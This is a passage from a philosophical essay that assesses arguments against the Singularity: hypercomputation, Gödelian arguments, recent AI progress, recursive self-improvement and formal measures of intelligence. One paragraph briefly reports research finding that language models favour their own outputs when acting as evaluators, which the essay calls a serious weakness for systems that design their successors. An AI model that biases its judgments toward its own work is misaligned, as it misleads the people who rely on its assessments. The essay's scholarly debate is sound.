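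The other is that mathematicians study functions and machines beyond the reach of Turing machines. In a 2022 Mind Matters News interview, *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, he similarly said that an infinite object "cannot be put into an algorithm", and he challenged anyone who disagreed to produce an AI that contributes to mathematics. AI systems have since done so. People don't put infinite objects into their heads either. Hamkins and Lewis described a machine that carries out infinitely many steps without carrying out those steps themselves. Mathematicians write finite proofs about such objects, and an ordinary program can check those proofs line by line.

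### Penrose, Gödel and Rapaport

Bringsjord does not accept every argument for his own conclusion. The best known comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, and relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the system cannot prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Penrose's most refined version. Suppose a formal system F captured all my methods of proof. I trust my methods, so I would have to trust F, and also F with the added assumption that I am F. I could then see that Gödel's statement for this enlarged system is true, although the system cannot prove it. My methods would therefore go beyond F, which contradicts the supposition.

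The argument works only if my methods are free of error and I know that they are. The logician Solomon Feferman and others objected that mathematicians are fallible, as *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) notes. Bringsjord also rejected Penrose's reasoning, and in 2000 he and Hong Xiao published a paper they called a refutation of it.

Gödel was more careful than Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about numbers that people can never solve. According to *On the possible Computational Power of the Human Mind*, he found the second option implausible and so seems to have believed the first. But he had an argument only for the either-or claim. Bringsjord was therefore at most reporting Gödel's opinion when he said in the 2022 interview that Gödel considered the Singularity impossible.

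The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport drafted the "yes" side of *Will AI Succeed?*, opposing Bringsjord. He argues that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. No such argument has won the general acceptance that Turing's proof about the halting problem did. Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think AI will fail.

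Rapaport's standard is right for a claim of impossibility, but the chapter claims only a reasonable doubt, which requires much less. His reply to other critics in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, that a perfect model of the mind may not be necessary, answers the chapter better. Even if people do hypercompute, a machine could equal them in science, business and conversation unless those activities depend on hypercomputation. Bringsjord's arguments give little reason to think they do, because the arguments are mostly about infinite tasks that nobody has ever completed. The possibility that people hypercompute should therefore lower confidence in P1 only slightly.

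### Anissimov's reply

Michael Anissimov quotes the chapter's three suppositions and says it is hard to see on what basis Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello claim that people are more powerful than Turing machines. He appeals to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and to decades of cognitive science that treat the brain as "a massively parallel Turing machine". He suspects them of human exceptionalism, the sense that people are too special for any machine to duplicate. He thinks science has repeatedly proved this attitude wrong, for example when biologists showed that humans are animals.

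This reply misses the point of the passage he quotes. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello wrote "suppose", and used the supposition only to show that the denial of P1 is consistent, which it can show however unlikely it is.

Anissimov's reply is much more relevant to the claim about reasonable doubt, because that claim depends on how plausible hypercomputing minds are. A Turing machine could reproduce every finite record of human behaviour, so observation alone cannot prove that minds hypercompute, and it is reasonable to prefer the simpler hypothesis that they do not.

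Anissimov also offers a more formal but weaker argument. He says cognitive scientists almost universally hold that intelligence consists of "fuzzy algorithms". By the Church-Turing thesis, Turing machines can compute anything an algorithm can, so he concludes that they can be intelligent. But the thesis covers only algorithms, and Bringsjord denies that all human thought is algorithmic. Anissimov's conclusion therefore depends on the view he attributes to cognitive scientists, which he admits is not universal.

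### Can a machine create a more powerful one?

In "Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle", the companion paper of 2012, Bringsjord also attacks the later steps of the Good-Chalmers argument. According to Chalmers's summary, the paper's main argument is that systems at the level of Turing machines (which Bringsjord calls M2) can never create systems above that level (M3), so a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI never reaches AI++. A secondary argument is that people are at M3 and AI is confined to M2, so AI can never even reach the human level.

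Bringsjord has since repeated the main claim. In his encyclopedia entry, he treats it as well known that a computing machine cannot create one at a higher level. His example is that a linear-bounded automaton, a Turing machine whose tape is limited in proportion to the length of its input, cannot create an ordinary Turing machine. In the 2022 interview, he used the claim to call the Singularity "a mathematical impossibility", a much stronger claim than the chapter's conclusion that S might be true.

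Whether the claim holds depends on what "create" means. A program that only prints a fixed text can print a complete description of a universal Turing machine, which takes up only a few pages. A linear-bounded automaton can run this program if its input is long enough to give it room for the text, and an engineer can then build the machine from the description. In this sense, the automaton has designed a machine of a higher class than itself.

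The automaton cannot carry out all of the universal machine's computations itself, because it would run out of tape. This is a theorem, but Good's argument requires machines that can design their successors, not machines that can do their successors' work. In the interview, Bringsjord objects that limits on a class of machines would be meaningless if the machines could escape them by creating smarter helpers. But the limits apply to what a machine can compute by itself, so they still hold when it has a helper.

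In a related objection, Chalmers argues that the theorem rules out creation only by an AI that relies on its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If some natural process can compute more than a Turing machine can, an AI that could observe and manipulate that process might send a factory an ordinary, computable series of instructions for using it to build a hypercomputer. If no such process exists, nobody can build a hypercomputer, because of physics rather than a limit on which machines can create which.

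His more basic objection is that AI++ does not need to be in a higher computational class. If people are at M2, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and the differences in intelligence between them are enormous. Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is near the top of the class, so it may have plenty of room for AI+ and AI++. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) makes the same point about undecidable problems such as the halting problem. They will stay undecidable, but a machine doesn't have to solve them to be superintelligent.

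This objection defeats the main argument. Computational class is a poor guide to intelligence in the ordinary sense, since a program that plays terrible chess and one that beats every human can run on the same laptop.

Chalmers has two objections to the secondary argument. First, he sees little reason to believe that people are at M3, since the companion paper does not argue for it and he thinks the Gödelian arguments fail. Second, even if people are at M3, he sees little reason to believe that AI must stay at M2. Human intelligence would then presumably come from some noncomputational process in nature, and engineers could try to use the same process in a machine.

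Bringsjord has two possible answers to this last objection. One is that, by the definition in his encyclopedia entry, a field that built something other than ordinary computers running programs would not be AI. But changing the name of the field would not stop anyone from building the machines.

The other answer is that human intelligence does not come from a natural process. Bringsjord is a substance dualist, meaning he believes that people are not physical things. He has argued that people hypercompute but brains are no more powerful than Turing machines, so people are not their brains. If he is right, engineers have no physical process to copy. But he and his co-authors cannot use this answer in the chapter, because they assume there, for the sake of argument, that humans are carbon-based computing machines. If carbon-based machines can hypercompute, the authors need to explain why artificial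 ones could not.

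## Are the premises probable, and what does "more intelligent" mean?

The charge of faith now depends on whether the three premises are probable. If each is more likely than not, someone who believes S because of them is a weak rationalist rather than a fideist. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello grant that believers can take this position, but say it would require a humility they have not seen in people who proclaim superintelligent machines.

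"Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" appears in *Singularity Hypotheses* alongside *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser and Salamon call it misguided to be 90% confident that human-level AI will arrive in the coming century. They think it also seems wrong to be 90% confident that it won't, and they claim only a "significant probability" that it will.

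### The evidence of 2012

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello give two examples of what machines could not do in 2012. The first is conversation, at which they say a sharp toddler "makes a mockery of" any machine. The second is automatic programming. They say no machine could write a program to compute a function on the natural numbers from its mathematical specification, even for functions as simple as those in introductory programming classes. A typical exercise might define f(n) as the sum of the numbers that divide n, so that f(6) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. A student solves it with a loop that tries every number from 1 to n.

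They then argue that P1 is improbable because no machine at the time could program as well as a mediocre novice, even though people had pursued the computational view of the mind since Aristotle and computer hardware already moved information far faster than brains do. They concede that this argument is weak.

Vinge replied that the programming task sounded feasible with the computers and software of 2012, at least at a level competitive with people. He had some grounds for this, since the computer scientists Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger had published a method in 1980 for extracting a program from a proof that every input has a suitable output. But such systems usually needed an expert to guide the proof, so Vinge was probably too optimistic about what they could do alone. He also complained that people call a milestone trivial only after a machine has passed it.

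Even if the examples were right, a long run of failures is weaker evidence about the next century than it seems. Muehlhauser and Salamon show this with a simple model in which a coin of unknown weighting decides each year whether human-level AI arrives. By 2012 the coin had come up "no AI" 56 times since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which launched the field. The table shows what that record would mean for four possible coins.

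| Chance of AI each year | Chance of 56 failures in a row | Chance of AI in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10^56 | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.3% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 57% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 10% |

The failures almost rule out the first two coins, so they are strong evidence that AI was not imminent. But they barely help us choose between the last two, only one of which makes AI likely within a century.

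If the count starts with Aristotle, the early years should carry almost no weight, because there were no computers and for most of those centuries hardly anyone was trying to build a thinking machine. Giving every year equal weight makes the record look much worse. With a 1% chance of success each year, the probability of 2,300 years of failure would be about one in ten billion.

### Why no method can program every function

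The chapter's programming challenge mentions an "arbitrary" function. If that means any function at all, people cannot meet the challenge either. Every program is a finite text, so a mathematician can arrange all programs in a numbered list. Let d(n) be one more than the output of program n on input n if the program halts, and 0 if it never halts. This function is well defined, but no program computes it, because every program on the list gives the wrong answer, or none, for its own number. People therefore could not write a program for d even if human minds hypercompute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also notes that Turing machines can compute only a tiny portion of the functions on the natural numbers.

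Limiting the challenge to computable functions does not make it fair. For any program p, let f(n) be 1 for every n if p eventually halts, and 0 for every n if it doesn't. Either way, a one-line program that prints 1 or prints 0 computes f. But choosing the right program requires knowing whether p halts, and no Turing machine can work that out for every p, so a person could do so only by hypercomputing.

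A fair test therefore uses the kind of function that human programmers can handle, such as the class exercises.

### Conversation and programming since 2012

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran controlled versions of Turing's test. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they were not just guessing. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Judges facing GPT-4.5 were right 27% of the time, so his prediction came true about 25 years late.

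Bringsjord wants a harder test. In the Mind Matters News interview, he said the game must last a long time and allow any judge, ideally Leibniz or Newton, because a chatbot might fool even Einstein for thirty seconds. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reports that people still disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test, and that those who think they have disagree about whether passing shows intelligence. But the chapter compared machines with a toddler, and no toddler could keep up five minutes of adult conversation. According to a footnote in the chapter, one of its authors had long ago conceded that machines would eventually pass the Turing test.

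Machines have also met the programming challenge. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. A separate program checked each proof, so a program that merely looked right would fail. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Many of the tasks were harder than a first-year exercise.

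In their encyclopedia entry, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu posed the related challenge of reading the rules of the board game Go in plain English and writing a program to play it. They noted that neither AlphaGo, which beat a top Go player, nor IBM's quiz champion Watson could do this. Language models now do it routinely.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, solved harder problems. People translated the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three of them, with Lean checking every step of its proofs. One was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. Writing a proof in Lean is much like writing a program, and these proofs were far beyond the ability of a mediocre novice.

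Such feats still do not cover everything a skilled person does. Much professional work, unlike contest problems and formal specifications, has no exact statement of what is wanted and no program that can check the answer. But Chalmers's P1 requires only the intelligence of an average human.

This shows that the chapter's examples were poor guides to what machines would soon do. Given the evidence available in 2026, P1 is at least probable. That doesn't prove that believers in 2012 were reasonable, because that depends on the evidence available at the time.

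### Bringsjord on language models

Bringsjord remained sceptical when language models appeared. In the Mind Matters News interview, apparently given before ChatGPT's release, he proposed tests that he thought a machine would fail. One was to write a coherent 500-word story from a single opening sentence. Another was to work out how many more apples Ryan and Jonathan, who have three and five, would need to reach the seventh prime number, and explain why. (The seventh prime is 17, so they need nine.) Ordinary chatbots can now do both. He was more hopeful about common sense, which many critics considered AI's greatest weakness, and expected machines to acquire the necessary background knowledge.

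In their October 2023 slides for a US intelligence research agency, *Identifying & Rectifying Defective and Deceptive “Reasoning” from LLMs*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2023) claimed that "GPT-4 Can't Reason (Validly)". They cited thousands of examples and called the failure "totally predictable" from mathematical theorems, which they did not name. They concluded that language models would be dangerous assistants for intelligence analysts.

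Language models make errors in reasoning, and the warning to analysts was sensible. But no theorem rules out a system built on a language model producing long chains of valid inference, and AlphaProof's solutions show that such a system can, since Lean would have rejected an invalid step.

Bringsjord and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which logic software corrects or rejects a model's reasoning as it works. They were promoting their own product, but the idea was good. AlphaProof and the vericoding project similarly combined a language model that proposes proofs with a program that checks them. Bringsjord was wrong about the limits of neural networks, but the checkable arguments that logicists demand have helped make the networks' output trustworthy.

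He could still say that these systems understand nothing. In the interview, he endorsed the philosopher John Searle's argument that computers only manipulate symbols, and he listed consciousness among the things machines lack. But S is about what machines can do, and Searle's own view of dangerous machines shows why the difference matters. Searle thought people need not fear malicious machines, because a machine without consciousness cannot have real malice. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu replied in the encyclopedia that a machine that can play chess can also play "the game of war", and that it could kill people without being conscious.

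### Can AI build better AI?

According to P2 and P3, machines will create more intelligent machines. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello give almost no evidence against P2 at this point, saying only that they have "no reason to think" AI could produce AI+.

There is now some reason to think the premises are probable, because AI companies already use their own models to write code for developing later ones.

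Having machines do part of the work is not yet an intelligence explosion, because the last few tasks that still need people hold up everything else. If machines did a quarter of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would still take 75% as long, so it would go only about 1.33 times as fast. If machines did 98% of the work, it would go 50 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times as fast. Muehlhauser and Salamon make this point in a note, following the economist Robin Hanson.

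Judging the results may be one of those tasks. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models such as GPT-4 tended to favour their own work when rating summaries of news articles. That is a serious weakness in a system that designs its successors, because it has to recognize when another design is better than its own.

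This bias counts against present models, but P2 is about machines that have reached the human level. A machine that could do everything human AI researchers do could presumably keep improving AI as they have. But an average human cannot do AI research, so a machine at Chalmers's minimum level might not be able to either. P2 still seems more likely than not, because weaker systems already help with this research.

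P3 has less support, because nobody has seen an AI+ at work. Its defenders must argue that each gain in intelligence will lead to further gains, and Thorstad's evidence that research gets harder applies most strongly to this premise. P3 is therefore the best reason to be undecided about the Good-Chalmers argument.

### Must believers explain the difference?

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello have a second argument, which they consider more principled. They write L(M) for the level of intelligence of a machine M, humans included. The argument runs as follows:

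1. Believers who defend the premises as probable claim to know that machines with L(HI) < L(AI+) will probably arrive.
2. Anyone who knows this must know what the difference in intelligence consists in.
3. Believers do not know what it consists in.
4. So they have no right to claim that such machines are probable.

The second step is false if it requires a theory that explains the difference in intelligence. People knew that humans are more intelligent than mice long before anyone studied neurons, and even now nobody can fully explain why. Likewise, if one chess program beats another in 95 games out of 100, a spectator who has seen neither program's code knows which one plays better.

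Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello could answer that the spectator has watched the games, whereas nobody has watched an AI+. But to forecast something, we only need to be able to recognize it. An athletics fan who knows what would count as breaking the marathon record can reasonably expect someone to break it within twenty years, without knowing whether better shoes, training or diet will be responsible.

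The argument is more persuasive as a demand for a criterion of this kind. If believers could not say what would count as a machine more intelligent than people, it would be unclear what they believed. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello say they searched believers' writings for "even an atom of an account" and found nothing, but several accounts existed.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published a formal one five years earlier, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed existing definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

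Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives the agent observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every computable environment, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

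Suppose for simplicity that there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/32.

| | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 |
| Agent B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.128 |

Agent A is slightly better in the simple environment, but Agent B has the higher score because it copes with both environments. By this measure, an AI+ is a machine with a higher score than any human.

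The measure has defects. No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. K also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions, and a different language could reverse the ranking of two agents. Despite these defects, the measure is an account of intelligence, which contradicts the chapter's claim that there is none.

Muehlhauser and Salamon define intelligence differently, as an agent's power to achieve its goals across many domains divided by the resources it uses. They also list ways a machine could surpass people. Engineers could copy a skilled machine thousands of times, edit its workings precisely, or give all its copies the same goals so that they cooperate without conflict.

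Vinge's account of "more intelligent" is the simplest. It describes a machine that passes a demanding Turing test and is then run much faster. In 1993 he called this "weak superhumanity" because he expected superhuman intelligence to involve much more than speed. In his reply to the chapter, he says this goal is as specific as the Turing test.

### Speed and computable functions

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello would reject Vinge's account because they think speed alone does not amount to intelligence. For example, they would not be impressed by aliens who played perfect chess just by running a method people already know on faster hardware. In the interview, Bringsjord says nobody calls Aristotle smart because he worked quickly, or thinks less of Proust for taking a long time over a sentence.

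Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello are right that running a bad program faster does not make it a good one, and Vinge agrees that the software of 2012 would be an absurd candidate at any speed. But Vinge's proposal starts from a mind already at the human level. Run a thousand times faster, that mind would do a century's thinking in about five weeks. Proust's slowness did not matter because he still finished his novel within his lifetime. If each sentence had taken him a year, he could not have written it. Bringsjord concedes that a mind has to be "fast enough to deliver".

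The other two accounts do not depend on raw speed. Legg and Hutter's formula scores what an agent achieves, while Muehlhauser and Salamon rate an agent lower for using more computing power. In their chess example, IBM's Deep Blue matched the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. In 2003 a program called Deep Junior matched him using a hundredth as many, thanks to better algorithms.

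The chapter requires a more specific difference, between the functions that humans can compute and those that AI+ can compute. If that means functions computable with unlimited time and memory, the requirement makes computational class the measure of intelligence, a measure Chalmers rightly rejects.

Legg and Hutter meet the demand if it refers to the functions that each agent actually computes. They treat an agent as a function that maps everything the agent has observed and done so far to its next action. Two agents that compute the same function get the same score, so any difference in score comes from a difference in the functions.

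In a footnote, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello also concede more than they seem to notice. They imagine machines that use all the world's digital information to do unprecedented things, such as preventing crimes before they happen. They call this idea of superintelligence coherent and say it "may in fact even be likely to materialize", but they deny that it would involve any fundamentally new function. Good's definition, which they quote, requires a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity, not one that involves a new function. People could recognize such a machine by comparing its work with their own.
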